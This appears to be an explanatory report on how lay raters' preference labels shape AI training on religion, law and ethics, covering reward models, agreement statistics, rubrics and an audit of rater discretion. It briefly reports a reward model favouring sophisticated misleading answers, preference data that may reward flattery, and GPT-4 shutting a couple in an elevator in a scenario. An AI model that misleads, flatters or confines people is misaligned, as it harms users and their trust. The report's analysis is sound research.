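# Lay annotators judging AI answers about religion, law and ethics

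## What a preference label records when the subject is contested

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on people's judgments of quality. A person reads a prompt and a model's two answers to it, then picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels, train the model on them, and collect more to see whether the new model is better than the old one.

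The people who choose between answers have often been lay annotators, meaning raters with no training in the subject. Their lack of training matters little for a birthday poem, but more for a question about what a church teaches, what a statute permits or whether a promise still binds. Religion, law and ethics are contested domains, where competent people disagree about the right answer or about whose standard decides it. A specialist, such as a lawyer, a religious scholar or a moral philosopher, may know far more than a lay annotator and still disagree with another specialist.

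### From a click to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out the full procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They began with GPT-3, a model that had learned only to continue text. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. For each of some 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked four to nine model answers. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, and from these pairs a second model, the reward model, learned to give any answer a single score. Finally, the model trained by imitation answered prompts from a third set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the model to earn higher scores,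 with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version.

The reward model turns choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_0$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left side is the probability that a rater picks $y_1$. The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between the two scores into that probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, one point gives 73%, and two points give 88%. Adding ten points to every answer's score does not change the probability, because only the gap matters.

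Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the chosen answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored that answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below.

The score therefore predicts which answer raters like these would choose. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested such predictions in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). When the labels concerned helpfulness, differences in score very closely matched how often raters actually chose each answer. The researchers concluded that users would prefer the trained model at a predictable rate, so long as the crowdworkers represented those users well. But a reward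 model that predicts choices accurately can still reward the wrong answer. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, theirs picked the better answer 86% of the time but made three confident errors. In each, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer with misleading content above an admission of ignorance.

### What the click leaves out

Much of what the rater had in mind never reaches the reward model, including how confident they were. Anthropic's interface let workers mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues dropped the pairs with the weakest preference and counted all the others equally. According to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on these methods, almost everyone who trains on such comparisons reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected".

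A preference label omits the labeller's reasons too. OpenAI's labellers also noted whether an answer contained invented facts, expressed an opinion or passed a moral judgment, but the formula used to fit the reward model includes only the prompt, the preferred answer and the other answer.

The rater's standard is even harder to recover. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One rater puts accuracy first, another referral to a doctor, and a third calming the user. These aims are all reasonable, and each can lead to a different choice of answer. The paper calls the rater's latitude in ranking them "discretion". The click records which answer the rater chose but not how they ranked the aims. It also gives little guidance on how the same rater would have judged a differently worded answer.

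### One click, three questions

A rater who compares two answers about religion, law or ethics may be deciding any of three questions. The doctrinal question is what a named tradition or legal system holds, whether or not it is right. The evaluative question is what is right, good or best to do. The presentation question is which answer is clearer, kinder, more complete or more pleasant to read.

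*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026), a benchmark of Christian questions for AI models, includes a case where all three arise. A user's Baptist grandmother and Catholic boyfriend disagree about whether his baptism as an infant was real, and the user wants to explain the matter to both. The two answers that follow are invented.

> Answer A. Catholics and Baptists mean different things by baptism. The Catholic Church teaches that God acts through the sacrament, so an infant can receive it, and it happens only once. Baptists teach that baptism follows a person's own profession of faith, so your grandmother doesn't consider the ceremony a baptism. You could explain to each of them what the other means by the word.

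> Answer B. It's lovely that they both care so much! All Christians agree that baptism is a symbol and that the faith in your heart is what counts. Neither of them is wrong, and love matters more than the details. You could tell your grandmother it was real to him, and tell him she means well.

Answer A is right on the doctrinal question and Answer B is wrong. Christians have no such agreement, and the Catholic Church teaches that baptism affects the person who receives it. But a rater can choose either answer with any of the three questions in mind.

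| Question in the rater's mind | A reason to click A | A reason to click B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal | It gives both churches' teaching correctly | The rater thinks every church treats baptism as a symbol |
| Evaluative | A family should face a real difference openly | Peace in the family matters more than precision |
| Presentation | It is clear and complete | It is warm and easy to read |

Annotators may also have religious reasons for their choice. A Baptist may reject Answer B because the user would be telling the grandmother that the baptism was real, while a Catholic may like it for that same reason.

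The six raters in the table have six different reasons, but their labels record only a preference for A or for B. If someone rewrote Answer A in the warm tone of Answer B, the rater who chose B for its warmth would probably switch, while the one who misunderstood Catholic teaching might well keep the same choice. Nobody could predict this from the original labels. The reward model has to learn from thousands of other pairs which features raters prefer, and if the warmer answer usually wins in those pairs, the model will tend to reward warmth in answers about sacraments as well.

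It is unclear what standard raters should use to choose between the answers. Chao classes the baptism dispute as one of "secondary doctrine", where accurate comparison matters more than picking a winner, and by that standard raters should prefer Answer A. But Chao concedes that calling the sacraments secondary is a Protestant way of sorting doctrine. In Catholic and Orthodox thought, they belong to the definition of the Church. So not every tradition would have the same reasons for asking raters to favour a fair comparison. As Ouyang and colleagues point out, labellers may also misread what the user wanted, because they did not write the prompts.

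### Ignorance and disagreement

A page of the Catholic catechism would correct a rater who mistakenly thinks that every church treats baptism as a symbol. A priest and a Baptist minister who have both read that page may still disagree about whether a particular man has been baptised. Both kinds of disagreement look the same in the labels, but they need different remedies.

A developer can reduce errors caused by raters' ignorance by supplying reference texts, letting raters skip what they do not understand, or hiring specialists. Adding more lay raters helps only if they make different mistakes, because a majority vote will not correct a misconception that most of them share.

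When knowledgeable people disagree, reference texts do little to settle the matter, and a specialist brings in one side of the dispute. The developer has to either choose and state whose standard applies, or keep the labels separate and record the tradition behind each. Sometimes it is enough to ask a narrower question. A priest and a minister can agree on whether an answer reports Catholic teaching correctly, even though they disagree about whether the teaching is true.

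The wrong remedy either biases the labels or preserves errors in them. If one Catholic priest labels every question about baptism, the labels will be well informed but will reflect Catholic views. A developer who keeps every lay annotator's preference as a valuable perspective will treat plain errors about the Catholic Church as points of view.

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive datasets. In a prescriptive dataset, the developer fixes one meaning of "better" in detailed guidelines and treats disagreement as noise. In a descriptive dataset, raters supply their own meanings, and their disagreement may be what is being studied. Kirk and colleagues ask developers to declare which they intend, and they found both attitudes on a single page of one early paper about learning from preferences. The prescriptive approach suits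 doctrinal questions, since a text or an authority can settle many of them, but it suits evaluative questions only if the developer is willing to take a side.

Preference labels often don't show whether people disagree about which answer is better. To save money, OpenAI had most of its InstructGPT comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. When several people label a pair and split evenly, the Bradley–Terry model gives both answers equal scores, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

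### What agreement measures

Researchers who collect several labels per item usually report how far the raters agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who clicked at random would agree on half of all pairs. An agreement coefficient subtracts what chance would give. The commonest one for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two raters each judge 100 pairs like the one about baptism, where each pair has a warm answer and a plain one.

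| | Rater 2 picks warm | Rater 2 picks plain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks warm | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Rater 1 picks plain | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 20 = 70 pairs, so $p_o$ is 0.70. By chance, both would pick the warm answer in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of pairs and the plain one in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so $p_e$ is 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, another common coefficient, also handles many raters and missing labels.

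Kappa depends on which categories the researcher uses. If the computer shuffles the answers and the researcher records only "left" or "right", chance agreement falls to about one half, and the same 100 pairs give a kappa of 0.40, because the raters' shared taste for warmth now counts as agreement beyond chance.

This is one reason a high agreement coefficient does not show that raters are judging the right thing. Two people who always pick the warmer answer will agree perfectly, even if neither has heard of Catholic teaching on baptism. Raters can also agree because they share a misconception or because the instructions gave them the same shortcut. A low coefficient does not prove incompetence either, since the priest and the minister would produce one on the evaluative question. To learn whether labels are correct, a researcher needs to compare them with an outside standard, such as a text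 or a qualified reader. The evaluative question has no outside standard that all parties accept.

### Who did the rating

Anthropic's first large datasets came mainly from American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and partly from workers on the freelancing site Upwork. Bai and colleagues looked for people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model, guessing that they would also judge well. When the team chose which workers to keep, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers mostly let workers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. They told workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with web links that led nowhere.

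The researchers relied on intuition because they expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as rules. They therefore looked for familiar tasks. Judging tone and clarity fits that description, but a church's teaching on infant baptism is unfamiliar to many raters and already written down.

OpenAI supervised its labellers more closely. For InstructGPT, it hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose them partly by how well they handled sensitive prompts and partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%. The researchers wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Most of the labellers were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged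 that the model followed the preferences of these labellers and of the researchers who instructed them. They did not claim that either group was the right source. Neither company tested candidates' knowledge of theology, law or moral philosophy when selecting labellers.

Agreement was moderate in both projects. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. If chance agreement is one half, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.26. OpenAI's screening may not explain its higher figure, because a second group of its labellers, who had taken no screening test, agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77%. Most of the prompts in both projects were everyday requests, so these figures don't measure agreement about doctrine or ethics.

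### Specialists, rubrics and model judges

Developers soon began to replace some human raters with model judges, AI models that score or compare answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback guided by written principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness.

Human comparison is still in use. In the July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card's section on these workers covers their pay and welfare but not their qualifications or instructions. According to the card, the later stages of training aim to produce behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) adds another source, the feedback that users send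 with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the account of training in the November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2. Lambert notes that the instructions laboratories agree with data vendors rarely become public, though InstructGPT's were an early exception.

Specialists are easier to find among the people who write rubrics, which are lists of criteria fixed in advance for scoring an answer. OpenAI built HealthBench, a medical test, with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes the test as containing 5,000 health conversations and rubrics that the physicians wrote. Anthropic also reports Claude Opus 5's results on HealthBench.

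Researchers also use rubrics as the reward in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each prompt has its own criteria, with positive weights for good features and negative weights for faults. A model judge answers yes or no to each criterion. The reward is the total weight of the good features present and the faults avoided, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, with minus signs ignored throughout.

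For the baptism question, a rubric might give 5 points for stating the Catholic view correctly, 5 for the Baptist view and 2 for warmth, with a weight of −4 on any claim that all Christians agree. The weights total 16, ignoring signs. Answer A states both views and avoids the fault, so it earns 14/16, or 0.88, even if the judge finds it cold. Answer B earns 2/16, or 0.13, for its warmth alone. The rubric scores doctrine separately from presentation, which a click cannot do. Anyone can inspect the weights, but somebody has to set them, and if warmth counts for 20 points, Answer B wins by 0.59 to 0.41. Somebody must also decide whether "neither of them is wrong" is a merit, a fault or neither, which means answering the evaluative question again.

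Experts sometimes write the criteria, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes training with such criteria across models from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained a research assistant on separate criteria for each question, argues that concrete items leave less room for a judge's bias. This is plausible for an item such as "states that Catholics baptise infants" but much less plausible for "treats both traditions fairly".

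*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI models to write rubrics for medicine and science because human-written ones were scarce. The models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer, as an approximation of expert guidance. This can work where specialists would accept the reference answer. But a priest and a Baptist minister would write different reference answers on whether the boyfriend's baptism was real, and the criteria would follow the one the developer chose.

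## Audits of preference datasets: how much is left to the rater

A rubric records its writers' choices about warmth, accuracy and fairness. In an ordinary preference dataset, raters make those choices for each pair of answers and don't record how. An audit can recover part of this by checking each pair in a finished dataset against a list of principles, then counting how often the principles would have decided between the answers and how often the rater agreed with them. Buyl and colleagues ran such an audit on two safety datasets and describe it as the first empirical study of discretion in AI alignment.

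### Judges and raters

The idea of discretion comes from legal philosophy. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but people can argue about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. Nobody can deduce the answer to a debatable case from the rule's wording, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding it. Hart granted that a sound decision in such cases seems to rest on some idea of what the law ought to be.

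Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, argued that law contains principles as well as rules. A rule either applies or does not, whereas a judge must weigh a principle against other principles. Dworkin accepted that judges have discretion in two weak senses: they have to use judgment, and sometimes nobody can overturn their decision. He denied that they have discretion in the strong sense, which would mean that no legal standard binds them. Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, rejected both this conclusion and the distinction between rules and principles on which it rests.

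The dispute between Hart and Dworkin matters for an audit of raters when principles conflict, as when one favours a kind answer and another favours an accurate one. On Hart's view the rater has a real choice, while on Dworkin's the rater can still get it wrong, because one answer may give each principle its proper weight and so be right. Buyl and colleagues cite both philosophers but follow Hart in their measures, counting a rater as arbitrary only when the principles agree and treating either choice as legitimate when the principles conflict.

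Unlike judges, raters don't give reasons for their decisions or face appeals. Caputo (2026) points out in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that a judge's reasons guide later judges who use the case as precedent. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, list other restraints on judges, including appeal courts, settled conventions for reading statutes, and a hierarchy that determines which law prevails. They found nothing comparable in the methods for training AI models on written principles.

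Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly relied on their own intuitions about harm, so they had something close to the strong discretion that Dworkin argued judges do not have. Scale makes this worse, because a trained model can repeat a rater's habit in millions of conversations at once, whereas precedents build up slowly enough for courts to correct them.

### Consensus, conflict and indifference

The audit starts by asking, for each principle separately, which of the two answers follows it better. Write $\mathrm{Pref}_c = 1$ if principle $c$ favours answer $y_1$, $-1$ if it favours $y_0$, and 0 if it favours neither. Each pair of answers then falls into one of three classes:

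$$
\begin{aligned}
\textbf{Consensus:}\quad & \text{some } \mathrm{Pref}_c \neq 0, \text{ and } \mathrm{Pref}_c \times \mathrm{Pref}_{c'} \neq -1 \text{ for all } c, c' \\
\textbf{Conflict:}\quad & \mathrm{Pref}_c \times \mathrm{Pref}_{c'} = -1 \text{ for some } c, c' \\
\textbf{Indifference:}\quad & \mathrm{Pref}_c = 0 \text{ for all } c
\end{aligned}
$$

The product of two preferences is −1 exactly when the two principles favour different answers. A pair of answers is in consensus when at least one principle favours one answer and none favours the other. In the remaining pairs, the rater has to exercise discretion, either by deciding which principle should take priority or by choosing on grounds outside the principles.

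A hypothetical example has 20 pairs of answers to questions about religion and three principles: report each tradition's teaching correctly, be kind, and refer the user to a qualified person where needed.

| Class | Pairs | What the rater did |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 10 | Followed the principles 7 times and opposed them 3 times |
| Indifference | 7 | Chose with no guidance from the list |
| Conflict (accuracy against kindness) | 3 | Sided with kindness twice and with accuracy once |

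Discretion arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs in which the rater, $a$, picks the answer that the principles oppose:

$$\mathrm{DA}(a) = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Pref}_a \times \mathrm{Pref}_c = -1 \text{ for some } c \;\big|\; \text{consensus},\ \mathrm{Pref}_a \neq 0\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Pref}_a$ is the rater's own choice on the same scale. The formula leaves out pairs where the rater has no preference. This rater scores 3/10, or 30%. The other ten pairs are excluded, so the figure is not a share of all the rater's labels.

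The conflict pairs show what the rater puts first. Principle supremacy is the share of conflicts between two principles in which the rater sides with a given one:

$$\mathrm{PS}_{c>c'}(a) = \Pr\big(\mathrm{Pref}_a \times \mathrm{Pref}_c = 1 \;\big|\; \mathrm{Pref}_c \times \mathrm{Pref}_{c'} = -1,\ \mathrm{Pref}_a \neq 0\big)$$

In the example, kindness takes priority in two-thirds of its conflicts with accuracy (a "supremacy" of 2/3), and accuracy in the rest. A principle that takes priority in every conflict is absolute. Buyl and colleagues give the European ban on torture as a legal example and contrast it with freedom of expression, which can be limited for public safety.

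To combine these results into one ranking of many principles, Buyl and colleagues give each principle a weight, much as chess federations rate players from their wins and losses. The function $\sigma$ from the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two weights into a prediction of how often one principle beats the other. A supremacy of 2/3 corresponds to a difference of about 0.69.

Discretion discrepancy compares two raters' rankings. Leaving ties aside, it is

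$$\mathrm{DD}(a,a') = \frac{\text{pairs of principles that } a \text{ and } a' \text{ rank in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs of principles}}$$

If one rater ranks accuracy first, referral second and kindness third, and another ranks kindness first, accuracy second and referral third, they agree only that accuracy comes before referral. They reverse the other two pairs, so their discrepancy is 2/3, or 67%. The discrepancy is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for exactly reversed ones, and 50% on average for two random ones.

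### Two safety datasets and 21 principles

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to the test sets of two public datasets. One was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworker choices, which developers had used in training more than 240 models by early 2025. They took 2,354 pairs from its harmlessness section. The other 16,422 pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness, safety and overall preference separately.

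Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind its labels. The researchers therefore used 21 statements that had served as the starting point for Collective Constitutional AI, an Anthropic project that asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The statements include being as helpful as possible, avoiding racism and sexism, respecting non-Western perspectives, and not posing as a source of official professional advice.

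The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which of the two answers to each prompt better followed a principle, or whether neither did, testing one principle at a time. They ran each comparison with the answers in both orders, because model judges sometimes favour whichever answer comes first. They discarded the cases where the order affected the verdict, which made up 0.7% of cases on HH-RLHF and 3% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

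One of the HH-RLHF prompts asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. The crowdworker preferred an answer that turned to how belief in God might be good for the friend. In the rejected answer, the assistant asked how the user wanted to persuade them. In GPT-4o's assessment, the principles "balance both sides" and "avoid harm" favoured the chosen answer, while "be helpful" and "be obedient" favoured the other, so the audit records a conflict resolved in favour of balance. The crowdworker may have been thinking of balance, or may have been a believer who disliked the request.

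### What the audit found

Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, and the rest showed consensus or indifference. Each principle on its own favored neither answer in more than half the pairs in both datasets. The table gives arbitrariness, as well as discrepancy from the human raters' overall preferences.

| Rater | Arbitrariness, HH (%) | Arbitrariness, PKU (%) | Discrepancy, HH (%) | Discrepancy, PKU (%) |
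|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, overall preference | 28.9 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| People, helpfulness only | – | 20.0 | – | 25.6 |
| People, safety only | – | 14.0 | – | 32.1 |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Reward model built on Mistral-7B | 22.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 16.1 |
| Most downloaded reward model | 21.0 | 18.3 | 28.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, before → after training | 66.1 → 67.3 | 48.2 → 50.3 | 69.0 → 71.2 | 51.3 → 51.9 |
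| Mistral-7B, before → after training | 8.0 → 9.1 | 58.7 → 60.1 | 39.1 → 43.9 | 42.3 → 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.93 | 35.1 | 25.1 |

In HH-RLHF, annotators chose against the consensus in more than a quarter of the pairs that had one, compared with about 50% if they had clicked at random. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so at half the HH-RLHF rate. Its annotators checked answers against 19 categories of harm and had to rank a harmless answer above a harmful one for safety. This may explain part of the difference, but the prompts, answers and annotators also differed.

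The reward models that the researchers trained on HH-RLHF opposed the consensus less often than the people whose choices they had learned from. This would make sense if some of the human opposition was noise, such as slips and passing moods, because a reward model can't predict noise and learns the more usual choice instead. Yet the models' rate of opposition stayed above 20%, which suggests that much of the human opposition followed a pattern. The reward models also make mistakes, since they matched the human label in only about 75% of HH-RLHF test pairs.

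When principles conflicted in the HH-RLHF dataset, human raters most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though they did not favor any principle every time. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, as one would expect in data collected to reduce harm.

Buyl and colleagues read too much into the low ranking of free speech for several of the raters they studied. They were alarmed that it ranked below working instructions such as "be helpful", because 173 countries have signed up to a treaty that protects freedom of expression. But their free speech statement asks the AI to avoid censorship "even when confronted with potentially harmful or offensive content", and a rater can support everyone's right to speak and still prefer that a chatbot decline to write a slur.

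### Is opposing the consensus arbitrary?

A rater may have had a good reason for a choice labeled arbitrary in the audit. The audit shows only that any reason the rater had was not among the 21 principles as GPT-4o applied them.

Measured arbitrariness can depend heavily on which principles the auditor lists. In the 20 pairs above, suppose the rater opposed the consensus three times because the answers it favoured were long-winded, and the auditor adds a fourth principle, "be concise". If the new principle supports the rater's choice in those three pairs and doesn't distinguish between the answers in the rest, the three pairs move from consensus to conflict. The rater followed the principles in all seven remaining consensus pairs, so arbitrariness falls from 30% to zero, even though the rater's labels are unchanged.

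Buyl and colleagues observe that adding principles to the list may reduce indifference but will probably produce more conflict, while narrower principles reduce conflict but leave more pairs with no guidance. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) starts from the raters' choices instead, converting each one into a set of likely preferences and looking for those that recur. This should catch principles that nobody thought to write down, but it cannot show whether they are good. If raters regularly reward flattery, a preference for flattery will appear in the results, and choices that follow it will no longer look arbitrary.

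The definition of consensus is also weak. A single principle can establish it if the other twenty favor neither answer, and each principle favors neither answer most of the time. Some raters who "oppose the consensus" are therefore disagreeing with GPT-4o's reading of a single sentence.

Several principles can agree on the wrong answer if none of them mentions a fact that matters to the case. In Buyl and colleagues' example of consensus, the principles favour "911" over "You should call the emergency telephone number". A rater who pictures a user in Britain, where the number is 999, has good reason to prefer the vaguer answer. Lawyers have argued over a similar case since Hart's article on a rule banning vehicles from a park. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, recounts the reply of the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who asked about a truck in perfect working order that serves as a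 war memorial. A truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, but Fuller held that one has to know the rule's purpose before deciding whether it should keep this one out. If Fuller was right, a rater who goes against a principle's wording, even in a core case, may be applying the principle well.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, builds on the audit and describes these choices differently. Razeghi draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, and would say that a rater who opposes a consensus has misread or ignored the text of the principles. That could describe an annotator who worked from written rules, but not the HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who gave their labels before Collective Constitutional AI published its statements and so could not have misread them.

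### The model judge's own discretion

Razeghi's description also depends on GPT-4o having interpreted the principles correctly. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even a single principle, such as "reject cruelty", can require discretion. They justify using a model by citing studies in which models matched or outperformed people at labelling. GPT-4o was also fairly consistent when they checked the effect of answer order, but that doesn't show that its labels were correct.

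The effect of such errors is easy to estimate under a simple assumption. Let $h$ be the true rate at which people oppose a consensus and $e$ the rate at which the judge gets the direction of the consensus wrong. If the two are independent, the audit will observe opposition at the rate

$$d = h(1-e) + e(1-h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \frac{d-e}{1-2e}$$

The audit does not estimate the judge's error rate, $e$, but the true rate at which people opposed a real consensus depends on it. If the judge errs in 10% of cases, the observed 28.9% implies a true rate of about 24%. If it errs in 20% of cases, the true rate is about 15%. If it errs in 28.9% of cases, people might never have opposed a real consensus.

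When GPT-4o was asked which answer was better overall, it opposed the consensus in fewer than 1% of pairs. As Buyl and colleagues point out, GPT-4o had produced that consensus itself, so the low rate is circular and isn't evidence of exceptional discipline. On HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet opposed the consensus in 9.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. If either of them had been the judge, a different model would probably have had the near-perfect score, and the human figure would have changed as well.

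Other work gives further reason for caution about model judges. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people or let them come to harm. Told of a deadly virus and a lockdown, it shut a couple in the elevator for their own safety. Later in the story, under the same laws, it let them out on the grounds that keeping them there would do more harm than good. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) audited models' choices among flights, apartments and hotels and found them inconsistent. Those choices are far from doctrine, but consistency ought to be easier there because they involve plain facts such as listed prices.

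One alternative is to use several judges and measure how much they disagree. A study by He and colleagues tested a panel of models on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that clearer rules and guidance on how to interpret them made the panel's verdicts more uniform. Disagreement within a panel at least shows which principles are hard to apply, though judges who agree may all have misread a principle in the same way.

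### From the reward model to the trained model

In the audit, Buyl and colleagues built two reward models that ranked the principles much as people did, with discrepancies of 14–21%. They then used these to train Llama-3 and Mistral, but the trained models' rankings differed far more from the human ones, with discrepancies of 44–71%. On HH-RLHF, Llama-3's ranking was further from the human one than a random ranking would be on average.

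Buyl and colleagues conclude that this kind of training may not be enough to pass human discretion on to a language model. Their figures show more specifically that it barely changed the scores of Llama-3 and Mistral on these measures. The two small models also behave differently from each other. Buyl and colleagues write that both oppose the consensus more than half the time, but in their table Mistral does so only 8–9% of the time on HH-RLHF and about 60% on PKU-SafeRLHF. A difference that large suggests that the answers depend heavily on the dataset or on how the model handles the question.

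The problem may be the question used in the audit. Training rewarded the models for writing better answers, but the researchers showed them two answers by someone else and asked which was better, with the option of choosing neither. They used this method because the probability a model assigns to a text it would never write is a poor guide to its preferences. But a model could learn to write answers that raters like without getting better at comparing answers it didn't write.

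Razeghi turns this into a general objection to audits of fixed answer pairs. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be a penalty for a bad answer $y$ to prompt $x$. An audit of a dataset and a test of the model in use estimate two different averages:

$$R_{\text{dataset}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}[\ell(x,y)], \qquad R_{\text{use}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[\ell(x,y)]$$

Both averages also use the same prompts. The first uses answers from the dataset, with distribution $q$, and the second uses the model's own answers, with distribution $\pi$. Suppose the dataset contains the two answers about the boyfriend's baptism in equal numbers, with a penalty of 1 for the one that misstates Catholic teaching and 0 for the other. The dataset average is 0.5. A model that gives the accurate answer 40% of the time, and otherwise asks whether the user wants the Catholic or the Baptist view, averages 0.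 Razeghi proves that the possible gap between the averages grows with the distance between the two distributions.

This limits what the audit can show about trained models, but it doesn't affect the findings about the human labels, because those labels are choices between fixed pairs.

### From safety labels to doctrine and law

Judging answers on any subject probably requires discretion, because it means applying general principles to particular cases. The percentages come from two safety datasets, one list of principles and one model judge, so they probably won't hold for other subjects.

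The list is a poor fit for doctrine and law. In another HH-RLHF conversation, a user asks whether government officials at fault in traffic accidents face the same rules as everyone else. The crowdworker chose a short answer that said they probably do and advised looking up the specific laws. The rejected answer said the rules for officials were probably at least as strict, but added that officials might be more likely to evaluate their own conduct. GPT-4o judged the chosen answer better on equality, human rights, democracy and avoiding professional advice, and the rejected answer better on helpfulness and balance.

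None of those principles covers whether either answer states the law correctly. Under the closest one in the whole list, the AI should give information only when it is very confident that the information is valid. The full wording of "Balance both sides" concerns controversial political issues, so GPT-4o was using its own discretion when it applied the principle to traffic fines here and to atheism in the earlier example.

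With a list like this, knowing the subject could raise a rater's arbitrariness score. For example, one answer to a parent worried about an unbaptised child might be warm but wrong about Catholic teaching, and another correct but plain. If the judge finds that kindness favours the warm answer and that no other principle applies, the consensus is for the warm answer. A priest who picks the correct answer would then count as more arbitrary on this pair than a lay annotator who picks the warm one.

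An auditor could add principles such as "reports Catholic teaching correctly" and have a qualified reader apply them with the catechism at hand. Arbitrariness would then have a clear meaning on doctrinal questions. If accuracy is the only principle at stake and a rater still picks the wrong account, the rater has probably made a mistake. On evaluative questions, people would still disagree about which principles belong on the list, as they do about what belongs in a rubric. For example, a principle that all traditions deserve equal endorsement would make both the priest and the Baptist minister look arbitrary whenever they stood by their own Church's teaching.

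Supremacy and discrepancy are safer to borrow, since neither assumes that one ranking of principles is correct. An auditor could use them, for example, to check whether lay annotators put kindness before accuracy more often than lawyers or clergy do. The auditor would need to know who gave each label, but Buyl and colleagues treat all the people behind a dataset as a single "human annotator". If half the raters always put a Church's teaching first and the other half always put family peace first, this single annotator will favor each principle about half the time and look like one indecisive person.

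## Datasets that record who disagrees with whom

To tell apart two groups of raters who disagree, a researcher needs each rater's individual labels, an ID that links the labels from the same person, and some facts about that person.

A disagreement between raters can have three sources. One rater may have made an error, by misreading an answer, clicking carelessly or not knowing a fact. The item may be ambiguous, so that the same person could judge it differently on different days. Or the two raters may hold stable views that differ, so that they would disagree every time.

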